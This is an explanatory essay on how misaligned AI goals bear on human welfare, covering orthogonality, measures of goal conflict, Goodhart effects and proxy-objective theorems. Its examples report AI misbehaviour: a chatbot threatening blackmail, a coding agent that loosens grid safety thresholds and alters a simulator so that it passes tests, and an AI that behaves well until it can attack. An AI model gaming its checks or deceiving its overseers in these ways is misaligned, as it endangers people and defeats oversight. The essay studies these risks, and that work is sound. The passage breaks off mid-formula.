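# Neutral, hostile or irrelevant: how the goals of misaligned AI bear on human welfare

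## Misaligned goals and their effects on people: the basic terms

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend or want. For more than twenty years, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over what would happen if such a system became far more capable than people. Some expect it to kill everyone, while others think many misaligned systems would do little damage. Much depends on the system's abilities and on its goals. An AI could aim to hurt people, be indifferent to them, or care about them in a slightly wrong way.

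### Agents, goals and utility functions

Most of the argument concerns AI agents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can adapt as it works through complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. A program that writes and tests software for hours on its own fits this definition. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means only that its behaviour steers towards that outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

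The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of an agent with a strange goal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody intends harm, but the team that builds the machine makes a serious mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

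This machine's final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is paperclips. Steel and electricity are instrumental goals, which it wants only because they help it make paperclips. If it learns of a way to make more paperclips without steel, it will stop wanting steel. Its final goal is much harder to change, because an agent judges a proposed change of goal by its current goals, and a machine that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them. Bostrom pointed out that the same reasoning would keep a friendly AI friendly.

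Economists and computer scientists often write an agent's preferences as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how much the agent prefers it. For the paperclip maximiser, the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it. The machine therefore prefers a world with no people and 1,000,001 paperclips to a world with eight billion people and 1,000,000 paperclips. When the results of an action are uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. A one-in-ten chance of 20,000 paperclips comes to 2,000, so the machine would choose it over a certain 1,000.

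Real AI systems may not maximise a utility function, and nobody writes one into a language model. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that many arguments about dangerous AI assume agents that have goals and optimise them, an assumption that may not be obvious. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the possibility of systems that run on a collection of habits, each suited to a particular context, without general planning. The utility function is best treated as a model that makes the argument precise, and conclusions that require an agent to maximise something relentlessly are only as reliable as that model.

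### What counts as misaligned

Definitions of misalignment, several of which Thorstad compares, differ over whether it concerns goals or conduct. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human point of view, while Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that stems from problems with a system's objectives. An agent that has a bad goal but behaves well for now is misaligned by Ngo and Bales's definition, but has not yet shown misaligned behaviour by Carlsmith's. Whether an AI is aligned also depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so an AI that faithfully helps its owner defraud strangers is aligned with its owner but misaligned with almost everyone else.

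Under any of these definitions, a slightly undesirable goal is enough to make a system misaligned. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This goal is undesirable, so the system is misaligned, but hardly anyone would worry about it.

Misaligned goals can arise without anyone choosing them. Developers often train a system on a proxy goal, a simplified objective that stands in for what people want. In one experiment that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes in view, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head. Training can also go wrong when the reward is a fair match for what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and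 went to the old spot. Neither agent had any goal concerning people, whether to help or harm them. But both agents were very simple, so they are poor evidence about what goals a far more capable system would develop.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with" almost any final goal. The name compares intelligence and final goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Under this thesis, a highly intelligent AI could aim to promote human welfare, calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom's thesis is a reply to a common objection to the paperclip maximiser, that anything clever enough to take over the Earth would see that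 paperclips are pointless.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, not wisdom. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday until the day comes. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral truths, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. He grants some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

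The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible and gives no probabilities. Bostrom says it does not mean that giving a superintelligence any goal one likes would be easy in practice, and he suspects that a machine that values only digits of pi would be easier to build than one that values human welfare. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. The thesis therefore removes one reason for confidence, the hope that a clever AI would be good because it was clever, but it is compatible with every AI ever built turning out to be kind.

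*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In living things the two developed together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair point about how minds have arisen so far, and it may bear on which artificial minds are likely. But Bostrom claims only that other combinations of intelligence and values are possible, and the objection does not show that they are impossible. It also offers little reassurance, since the values that evolution gives an organism serve that organism and its kin, and often harm other species. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion from evolution. He argues that an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it had evolved, whereas an AI need not care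 about any of them.

Writers on AI also use "orthogonal" to mean that an AI's goals are unrelated to human ones. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues that an indifferent AI would kill people "if the AI's goals are orthogonal to ours" and more resources would help it achieve those goals. Soares is comparing one set of goals with another, whereas Bostrom's thesis compares goals with intelligence. A superintelligence devoted to human happiness would be consistent with Bostrom's thesis, but its goals would not be orthogonal to ours in Soares's sense. "Unrelated" is a clearer word for that sense.

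### What a goal contains and what its pursuit does

A goal can bear on people in one of three ways. A hostile goal is a final goal that is better fulfilled when people are worse off. An indifferent goal gives no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to them. A caring goal is better fulfilled when they are better off. A small formula makes the difference plain. Let an agent's utility be

U = P + c × W

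where P is the number of paperclips, W is some measure of human welfare, and c is the weight that the agent puts on welfare. If c is negative the goal is hostile, if c is zero it is indifferent, and if c is positive it is caring. The plain paperclip maximiser has c = 0.

Whether an AI's goal is hostile, indifferent or caring toward people is separate from how pursuing that goal affects them. The effect can be harmful, beneficial or near-neutral, where near-neutral means that people fare about as well as they would have without the AI. A hostile goal may do no harm, an indifferent goal may affect people substantially, and a caring goal may fail to do good.

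An AI with the goal of making people suffer would have little effect on the world if it ran on a single sealed computer that its owner was about to switch off. Hostile words are weak evidence of a hostile goal. Bengio and colleagues recount that an early version of one leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail and hacking. They count it as misaligned because nobody had intended such messages, but they do not infer that it had a hostile goal.

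An AI with an indifferent goal can still benefit people for as long as helping them serves that goal. Bostrom describes an AI that values only the digits of pi, in a situation where its best way to get more digits is to promote human welfare. If circumstances changed so that it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had stayed the same. Bostrom thinks this is a real danger because resources and security are useful for almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

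Caring goals can do harm in at least two ways. First, the AI may care about the wrong thing. Bostrom warned of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that looks desirable beforehand but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to their flourishing. An AI that wanted everyone to feel content might create one by keeping the whole population pleasantly drugged. Second, the AI may care too little. If c in the formula is positive but tiny, enough paperclips will outweigh any loss of welfare. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that value some other goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity, which means permanently taking away people's ability to shape their own future.

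The designers' intentions are also distinct from the system's goal. Thorstad quotes a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person to test its drugs. The request was well meant, but the goal, read literally, is indifferent to people because it gives weight to a cure and to speed, and none to those in the trials. Thorstad is sceptical that advanced systems would read a request so literally. He put the case to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which rejected the plan for sound moral reasons. This is some evidence that such models can interpret requests as people intend them. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do if a cure really were its only final goal, since such an agent could recognise the moral objections and give them no weight.

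### Neutral compared with what

Calling an effect neutral means comparing it with a baseline, and at least three could be used: life as it is now, life if nobody had built this AI, and the best future people could realistically have had.

Whether an AI harms or benefits people can depend on whether the outcome is compared with the present or with the world as it would have been without the AI. Suppose an AI froze living standards and medicine at today's level forever. Nobody would be worse off than at present, but the AI would have done enormous harm compared with a world in which medicine went on improving. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could also protect people from other catastrophes, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. If such a war were otherwise coming, an AI that merely kept life as it is would benefit people greatly compared with the world without it. The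 definition of a near-neutral effect given above uses the world without the AI, which is the natural comparison for asking what difference the AI made.

The future that people could have had matters most when an AI takes a great deal that nobody is using yet. Imagine one that claims every other star and planet but leaves the Earth and the Sun alone. Daily life would go on as now, and for many generations it would go on much as if nobody had built the AI. By both of those standards the effect is near-neutral. Against what humanity might have become, had it been free to settle other stars, the loss is vast. (Over millions of years the two comparisons run together, because a world without the AI might itself have led to the stars.)

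People who agree on every fact of such a case can still disagree about how bad it is. In the discussion beneath Soares's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the cosmos, and that nobody should falsely tell them they will almost certainly die. Soares replied that his main concern is to make the future of the physical universe wonderful. He agreed that people should not say "humanity will die" when they mean that humanity will be confined to the solar system, an outcome he considers unlikely anyway. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, estimated that if AI systems acting against human intentions seized effectively all power (an AI takeover), the chance of billions of deaths would be around 50%. He added that he cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation,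 and not only about whether people literally die. An estimate of how dangerous misaligned AI is is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these losses it covers.

### The case of indifference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to discuss the danger at length, expressed the worry about indifferent goals in a sentence that Soares quotes: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." The AI he has in mind kills people while pursuing a goal that contains nothing about them.

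*Misalignment or misuse?* gives a broader reason to expect harm: humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals an AI might have would be bad for them. Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, questions the premise that a powerful misaligned AI would use its power against human welfare, and looks to evolutionary biology and game theory for other ways powerful agents come to coexist. Christiano, in his reply to Soares, accepts that an AI might kill people for their resources without caring about them either way, but thinks mass death is more likely to happen in other ways, such as through a war between AI systems. Yudkowsky's sentence describes something that could happen, but leaves open how often indifference would lead to harm.

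## Opposed, unrelated and shared goals: how conflict is measured

Two parties' goals can clash completely, coincide completely or fall in between. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, has exact models of both extremes. A game lists each player's options and each player's payoff for every combination of choices.

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total however the game ends, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a penny from the second if the sides match and loses a penny to the second if they differ. In a common-payoff game, each player gets the same payoff as the others in every outcome. Two hikers who have lost each other and want only to meet again are playing such a game. They may still fail, even though they want the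 same thing, because each has to guess where the other will go.

An AI would be in a constant-sum game with people if its utility were the negative of human welfare, and in a common-payoff game with them if it valued only human welfare. For an AI with an indifferent goal, the degree of conflict depends on the situation.

### Correlation and angle

Correlation puts a number on the cases in between. List the possible outcomes, and next to each write what it is worth to the AI (u) and what it is worth to people (v). Then

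ρ = average of (u − ū)(v − v̄) ÷ (σᵤ × σᵥ)

where ū and v̄ are the averages of u and v over all the outcomes, and σᵤ and σᵥ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely they vary. If outcomes that are unusually good for the AI tend to be unusually good for people, ρ is positive. It reaches 1 in a common-payoff game and −1 in a constant-sum game. At 0 there is no overall tendency either way.

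Multiplying all of the AI's utilities by 1,000, or adding 50 to each, leaves ρ unchanged. This is sensible because utility has no natural unit. A paperclip maximiser that scores 1,000 points per paperclip makes the same choices as one that scores one point per paperclip.

The correlation is also the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one for each utility function. Each arrow has one coordinate per outcome, equal to that outcome's utility minus the function's average. The angle is 0° for shared goals, 90° for unrelated ones and 180° for opposed ones.

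Researchers use these measures in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward function that scores each step it takes. Reward functions are awkward to compare because two of them can look different and still call for the same behaviour. One robot might get a reward only for reaching a door, while another also gains points for each metre of progress and loses them again for each metre of retreat. Both have the same best route. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC that strips out differences of this kind (known as potential shaping), computes the correlation of what is left over a sample of possible steps, and converts it to a distance:

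D = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and opposed ones 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that rescaling or shifting the rewards does not change the distance.

The measured distance between two rewards can depend heavily on the sample, and Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function, Mirage, to expose this weakness. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. On steps taken by an agent moving at random, which rarely came near the spot, the EPIC distance was 0.017, equivalent to a correlation above 0.999. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, about as badly as agents trained on the worst of the other rewards, while agents trained on the true reward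 scored −5.2. When the researchers mixed random steps with expert ones to cover more ground, the distance rose to 0.397. A sample of ordinary behaviour can therefore miss the places where an agent optimising the reward would go.

### How a shared budget turns unrelated goals into opposed ones

Suppose an AI values only x, the number of machines it runs, and people value only y, the amount of food they have. If x and y can each take any value from 0 to 10 independently, and every combination counts equally, the correlation between x and y is 0. The AI will choose x = 10 and has no reason to prefer one level of y to another.

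Now suppose that machines and food both need land, and that all ten available units are in use, with x units for the AI's machines and y for people's food, so x + y = 10. Across the possible outcomes, the correlation between x and y is −1. The AI's best choice is x = 10, which leaves people with nothing, even though its goal has not changed. If the AI had ten units of its own and people had another ten that it could not touch, it would still choose x = 10, but y would stay wherever people had set it.

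So a measure of conflict must account for what is possible as well as what each side wants. EPIC deliberately leaves out the rules by which actions lead to results. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of measures that include them. Under any STARC measure, the distance between two reward functions is 0 only if they rank all policies (complete rules for how to act) in the same order.

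Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure from this family that fits the land example. They project each reward onto the space of things that policies can bring about, then measure the angle between the projections. Before projection, the AI's goal is an arrow along the x axis and people's goal is an arrow along the y axis, so they are 90° apart. With all the land in use, the only possible movement is along the line x + y = 10. Projected onto that line, one arrow points towards more machines and the other towards more food, so the angle between them is 180°.

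Their work also shows how conflict can arrive late. Suppose that some land is still empty, so that x + y can be anything up to 10, and that the AI cares a little about people, with utility x + ½y. It starts from x = 2 and y = 2 and always moves in the direction that raises its utility fastest. At first both quantities grow, and anyone watching only this stage would see an AI that is good for people. The land runs out at x = 6 and y = 4. After that, each unit the AI moves from food to machines adds 1 to its utility and subtracts only ½, so it keeps moving land until x = 10 and y = 0.

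Karwowski and colleagues identify this change of direction at a boundary as the mechanism behind Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, using pairs of random reward functions and blends of the two. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, optimising the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The worlds are tiny and the rewards artificial, so the percentage is weak evidence about real systems, but the mechanism requires only a boundary and a strong enough optimiser. Formal results on objectives that leave out something people value support a similar conclusion for many goods at once.

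The experiment also relied on the fact that, when there are many possible outcomes, two reward functions drawn at random are almost always at close to 90° to each other. Training does not give AI systems goals at random, but if it did, nearly all of those goals would be unrelated to ours, and very few would be opposed to ours before any constraint came into play.

### What players want and what they do

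Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, considered how to measure alignment between players while studying how agents compete for power. He saw merits in correlation but had three objections. It is symmetric, so A is always as aligned with B as B is with A. It does not account for how the players behave. It also gives every outcome equal weight, including those that no sensible player would bring about.

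The last of these can be badly misleading. Suppose two people each decide whether to give the other their savings. If only one does, the giver loses 5 and the receiver gains 5. If both do, they end up where they started, at 0. If neither does, each earns 1 in interest. Keeping the money is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both will keep it and gain 1. But the correlation of their payoffs over the four outcomes is −0.97, which looks like almost total conflict. Nearly all of that comes from the two outcomes in which only one person gives, and neither person would choose to risk giving.

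Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a measure that Turner accepted as a solution. It applies to a particular outcome and asks how well B treated A, given what A did:

alignment of B with A = (A's payoff − the worst B could have given A) ÷ (the best B could have given A − the worst B could have given A)

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The correlation between their payoffs is −0.69 whatever they choose, but the other measure scores each player's choice separately. Suppose A cooperates and B defects. B scores 0 because it gave A 0 when it could have given A 3. A scores 1 because it gave B 5 when it could have held B to 1.

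The formula does not include B's own utility, so a player who deliberately loses at matching pennies scores 1, even though the game is constant-sum. The score measures how B acted, but it does not measure why B acted that way or what B would do tomorrow. A treacherous AI waiting for a chance to attack could score 1 every day until it attacked. People who call an AI aligned usually mean that it would treat them well across a wide range of situations, and a score for one outcome cannot establish that.

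In the land example, an AI that takes all ten units scores 0, since it could have left people all ten but left them none. If the AI and people have separate land, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, because nothing the AI does affects people. An AI that cannot affect us is therefore neither aligned nor misaligned by this measure, which seems right.

### Separating goals from skill

Turner wanted a measure that reflected how players behave, but Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, argue that a measure of alignment should leave behaviour out. They study games in which people delegate decisions to machines that interact with one another, such as two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a scenic coast road. A car fails at alignment if it prefers the motorway when its passenger would rather take the coast road, and at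 capability if it aims for the right route but works it out wrongly. They treat alignment as a property of the game, meaning the options and what each outcome is worth to each party, and capability as a property of how the agents play it.

They considered counting only the outcomes that self-interested players might reach, as Turner's objection would suggest, but decided against it. The outcomes players reach depend on their skill, so such a measure would mix skill with preference. Two parties also disagree about an outcome just as much even if neither can bring it about.

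Their alignment score for a person and a machine runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. With the settings they use in their experiments, it equals one minus the distance D given above, so unrelated preferences score about 0.29. An individual machine's capability is the share of its attainable utility that it secures, given what the others do. Any level of alignment can occur with any level of capability. In the land example, an AI that claimed only four units because it was incompetent would leave people six, even though its goal conflicted with theirs as much as before.

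Sourbut and colleagues also prove a limit on how much people can lose, compared with the best average result available to them. This limit falls as the machines become better aligned with their owners and more capable, both individually and as a group. Yet they show that machines that serve their owners perfectly and play with perfect individual skill can still lose almost all of the possible benefit by failing to cooperate with one another, so serious harm can occur even when no machine is misaligned.

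### Who is counted, and over what

Every measure so far compares two parties at a time or treats one group as a unit. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead defines misalignment as the probability that two agents picked at random from a population have incompatible goals in a given problem area. The fuller version of this measure also gives more weight to a pair's conflict if both agents care about the area.

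Kierans and colleagues give an example with three agents: a shopper, a shop and the shop's recommendation software. Misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, where all three benefit from a quick and convenient order, and 0.42 for household goods, where the software pushes late-night impulse purchases that the shopper will regret. The researchers chose the underlying conflict values to illustrate the method, so the figures don't describe a real shop, but the example shows that the same three parties can be nearly aligned in one area and at odds in another.

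The model doesn't account for how much power each agent has. If 999 people share one goal and a single AI has a goal incompatible with it, misalignment is 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.002, because that is the chance that a random pair includes the AI. The result would be the same whether the AI were a chatbot or controlled every power station on Earth. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out power, as well as any benefits that one agent's goal might bring to another.

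They also assume that an agent with no goal in an area conflicts with nobody there. An AI indifferent to human welfare would therefore count as perfectly harmless if the area were "human welfare", though it might be in conflict with everyone if the area were "land use".

### What a single number can say about harm

A small distance between an AI's goal and people's goal is good news, provided that the measure takes in everything the AI might do. Skalse and colleagues prove this for STARC measures. Suppose the AI switches from one policy to another that it rates at least as highly. People's loss is then at most

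U × d × (people's best possible result − their worst)

where d is the distance between the two goals and U is a constant that does not depend on the goals. However clever the AI is, a small enough d keeps the loss small.

A large distance is less informative. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower limit, but it guarantees only that some harmful change in behaviour exists that would leave the AI no worse off by its own goal, not that the AI will make that change. In practice, larger distances do tend to accompany larger losses. Over 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated worlds, one STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, against 0.78 for EPIC. In those worlds, however, a single agent controlled everything that anyone could control, which is much closer to the position of an AI that has already taken over than to that of one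 that still has to deal with other people and machines.

Numbers near the middle of the scale are the easiest to misread. Suppose that an AI, humanity and 98 other parties all want shares of the same 100 units of land. Across all ways of dividing the land, the correlation between the AI's share and humanity's is −1/99, or about −0.01, because most of what the AI gains comes from the other 98 parties. By this measure the AI's goal and humanity's are practically unrelated, but the AI still does best by taking all 100 units, leaving none for humanity.

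Correlation also doesn't measure how much is at stake, because it leaves out the size of the gains and losses. It is −1 both when an AI and a passenger compete for the last seat on a train and when an AI and humanity compete for the only breathable air. To estimate harm from the degree of conflict, one also has to know what the AI can control, how much of it the AI would use, and what people would have left.

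## Why pursuing an unrelated goal can still harm people

People who clear a rainforest for farmland usually have nothing against the animals that live there, but the animals die anyway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use this comparison to describe the central worry that a misaligned AI would pursue a goal that fails to capture what people want and cause a catastrophe as a by-product. They add that the animals would arguably be much worse off if people tortured them on purpose.

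*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can carry out its task effectively and still produce consequences its designers wanted to avoid. A less competent AI may even be safer, since an AI has to be good at achieving its goal before it can take much from anyone else. Two mathematical models make the idea precise. One concerns goals that omit some things people value, and the other concerns how much a very capable AI's goal must reflect human preferences for the AI to pursue it safely. Both give conditions under which competent pursuit of the wrong goal is disastrous, but the size of the disaster depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

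### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a set of attributes that people want more of, such as health or clean air. The designers give an AI a proxy goal that mentions only some of these attributes. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Raising an attribute uses up limited resources, and lowering one frees them. The AI keeps changing the world until it scores as high as it can on the proxy goal.

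Their Theorem 1 concerns where this process ends. If the world settles in a final state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy goal leaves out.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the world has settled with some attribute that the AI's goal leaves out, such as clean air, still above its minimum. The AI could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources for something its goal includes. That would raise its score, so the world had not settled. The AI therefore gains by using up clean air until it reaches its minimum, even though it has nothing against clean air.

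Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to a website's users. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. People's utility is the sum of these four values, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest when each value is 5, which uses the full 100 (4 × 25) and gives a utility of 20.

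Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy goal. Suppose that both start at 2, that diversity and well-being start at 6, and that no value can fall below zero. The total is 16. If the AI raises the two values in its goal together, and lowers the other two together once spare attention runs out, the total climbs until all four values are at 5. This total of 20 is the best outcome available to people. The AI continues because its own score is still rising, and stops when revenue and engagement have each reached √50, or about 7.1, and diversity and well-being are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

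People have lost almost 30% of what they could have had, and they are somewhat worse off than before the AI arrived. If the four values had started at 1, 1, 4 and 4, for a total of 10, the same AI would have reached the same outcome and left people better off. An AI whose goal leaves out half of what people care about can therefore still do them some good.

### How far the forgotten things can fall

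Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this example meets their conditions for unlimited loss. But with a floor of zero, the total can never end below 10, which is the result when the AI puts everything into a single attribute. Lowering the floor wouldn't change that, because the budget counts the square of each attribute's value. Reducing diversity to −3 would use as much attention as raising it to 3, so the AI would stop at zero.

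A different budget shows what a lower floor can do. Suppose that people value a factory's output, x, and the quality of the air, y, and that their utility is x + y. Producing x units of output costs x + x², so each unit is dearer than the last. Clean air costs the same above zero, and below zero each unit of air quality that the factory gives up frees one unit of budget. The budget is 12. People would choose x = 2 and y = 2, for a total of 4. An AI that values only output drives the air to its floor, with these results:

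| Lowest possible air quality | Output the AI reaches | People's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −8 | 4 | −4 |
| −98 | 10 | −88 |
| −9,888 | 99 | −9,789 |

The AI has the same goal and competence in every row. In the first row it deprives people of a quarter of what they could have had, and in the last it ruins them to produce 96 extra units of output.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which losses like these have no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, any proxy goal of the kind described, and any attribute that the proxy leaves out, people end up at u or below if the floor of that attribute is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers chose and whichever route the AI takes, so picking the proxy more carefully doesn't help. The result holds if and only if the set of possible worlds that give people at least u is compact for every u. Loosely, this means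 that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

The compactness condition fails if people will trade one good for another at a constant rate without limit. Suppose each unit of output (x) and air quality (y) uses one unit of budget, so that x + y can be at most 10, and people's utility is x + y as before. The AI can then lower air quality to −1,000,000 and raise output to 1,000,010 while utility stays at 10. Real preferences are rarely like this. A second car is worth less to most people than the first, and no number of cars makes up for having nothing to breathe. The condition is therefore reasonable, and the floors matter more in practice, because a website with the least possible variety of articles is dull, while air with the least possible oxygen kills everyone.

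The model's most important assumption is that everything people value draws on resources the AI can redirect, as in the earlier example, where the machines and the food shared one stock of land. The AI can't trade away things people value that lie outside its reach. The theorems describe the eventual outcome when an AI starts out in control of whatever people depend on.

Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model considers too narrow a range of proxies, since a goal might mention everything people value and still be a simplification. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their AI cares about every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it trades these off at the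 wrong rate, its preferred plan may be to serve as many meals as the budget allows and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

In general, Cross and colleagues prove that some goal of this kind brings people's utility down to a given level or lower if and only if some world at that level has no attribute that could be raised without lowering another. In the website example, one such world has revenue at 10 and everything else at zero. An AI that gave a little weight to all four attributes could therefore leave people with a total of 10, worse than the 14.1 they get from an AI that ignores two of them.

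This shows that mentioning everything is not enough, but not that disaster is likely. Cross and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. In another of their models, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It agrees with people about three of the settings but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Such a goal is possible, but the model doesn't show how often training would produce it. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the goals that training might instil, which they leave for later work.

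### Useless, catastrophic and worse

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to go beyond showing that harm is possible. They compare an AI that pursues an arbitrary goal with one that does nothing sensible, and define three reference points on a scale of human preferences from −1 to 1.

The highest value results when an AI acts without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. Marklund and colleagues call it the contemporary value, V₀, because it is roughly what people have before the AI does anything. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and lies there, useless but harmless.

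The middle value is the primordial value, V̄, the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal with full knowledge of how the world works. Here the robot is superintelligent, and its goal is whatever a random, untrained network scores highly. It would do everything in its power to bring about the images with the highest scores, which may look nothing like the world as people know it. Marklund and colleagues take V̄ to be close to zero and far below V₀.

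The worst outcome for people comes from pursuing the exact reverse of human preferences, which the discussion of hostile goals covers. An AI with an arbitrary goal destroys most of what people have built, but it has no reason to bring about the outcomes they fear most.

Marklund and colleagues also give a more realistic case, in which a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent types at random, its changes will probably fail review, and the grid will keep running as before. Suppose instead that the agent is highly skilled and is rewarded for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because a safety system shuts equipment down when a sensor reading crosses some threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the grid still passes the tests. These changes, which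 only a competent agent could have made, put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Random behaviour seems safe for the grid and the robot, but it won't be safe everywhere. Pressing buttons at random is harmless in most computer games but dangerous in an airliner's cockpit. The middle reference point is harder to accept because it assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. An arbitrary goal is catastrophic in this model because Marklund and colleagues assume that competent agents with such goals bring about worlds of almost no value. The robot story makes that assumption plausible, but they don't derive it.

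They have since become dissatisfied with it themselves. In their later paper, which appeared in November 2026, Marklund and colleagues call an earlier version of this reference point problematic, because it relies on non-obvious facts about what an agent with an unrelated goal would in fact achieve. They replace it with the orthogonal value, which is the value to people of a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences and is very simple to describe. The new upper reference point, the baseline value, is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. An outcome V then counts as catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

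V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal).

In a small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any result of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half.

The computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks, shows how large the drop in value can be. Suppose a player spends a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. If every cell is then filled at random, the result will almost certainly contain no houses or parks, nor any of the giant spider-shaped buildings that a player with a phobia would hate most. This is a disaster for the player, but far from the worst possible world.

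The new definition avoids the disputed assumption by no longer mentioning agents with unrelated goals. It measures how bad a world unrelated to human preferences would be, but does not establish whether an AI with an unrelated goal would produce one. An AI in Minecraft that wanted one distant block to be gold could achieve that without touching the city. The catastrophic conclusion still requires an argument that the AI's goal would lead it to rearrange most of what people care about.

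### How much the AI's goal must contain

The main result of the March paper is a lower limit on how much information about human preferences an AI's goal must contain if a fully capable AI is to pursue it safely. Let r* be people's true preferences and r̂ the AI's goal. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits that the goal carries about the preferences, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let V† be the safety threshold, below which an outcome counts as catastrophic. Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues states that if the AI's average result is at least V†, then

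I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

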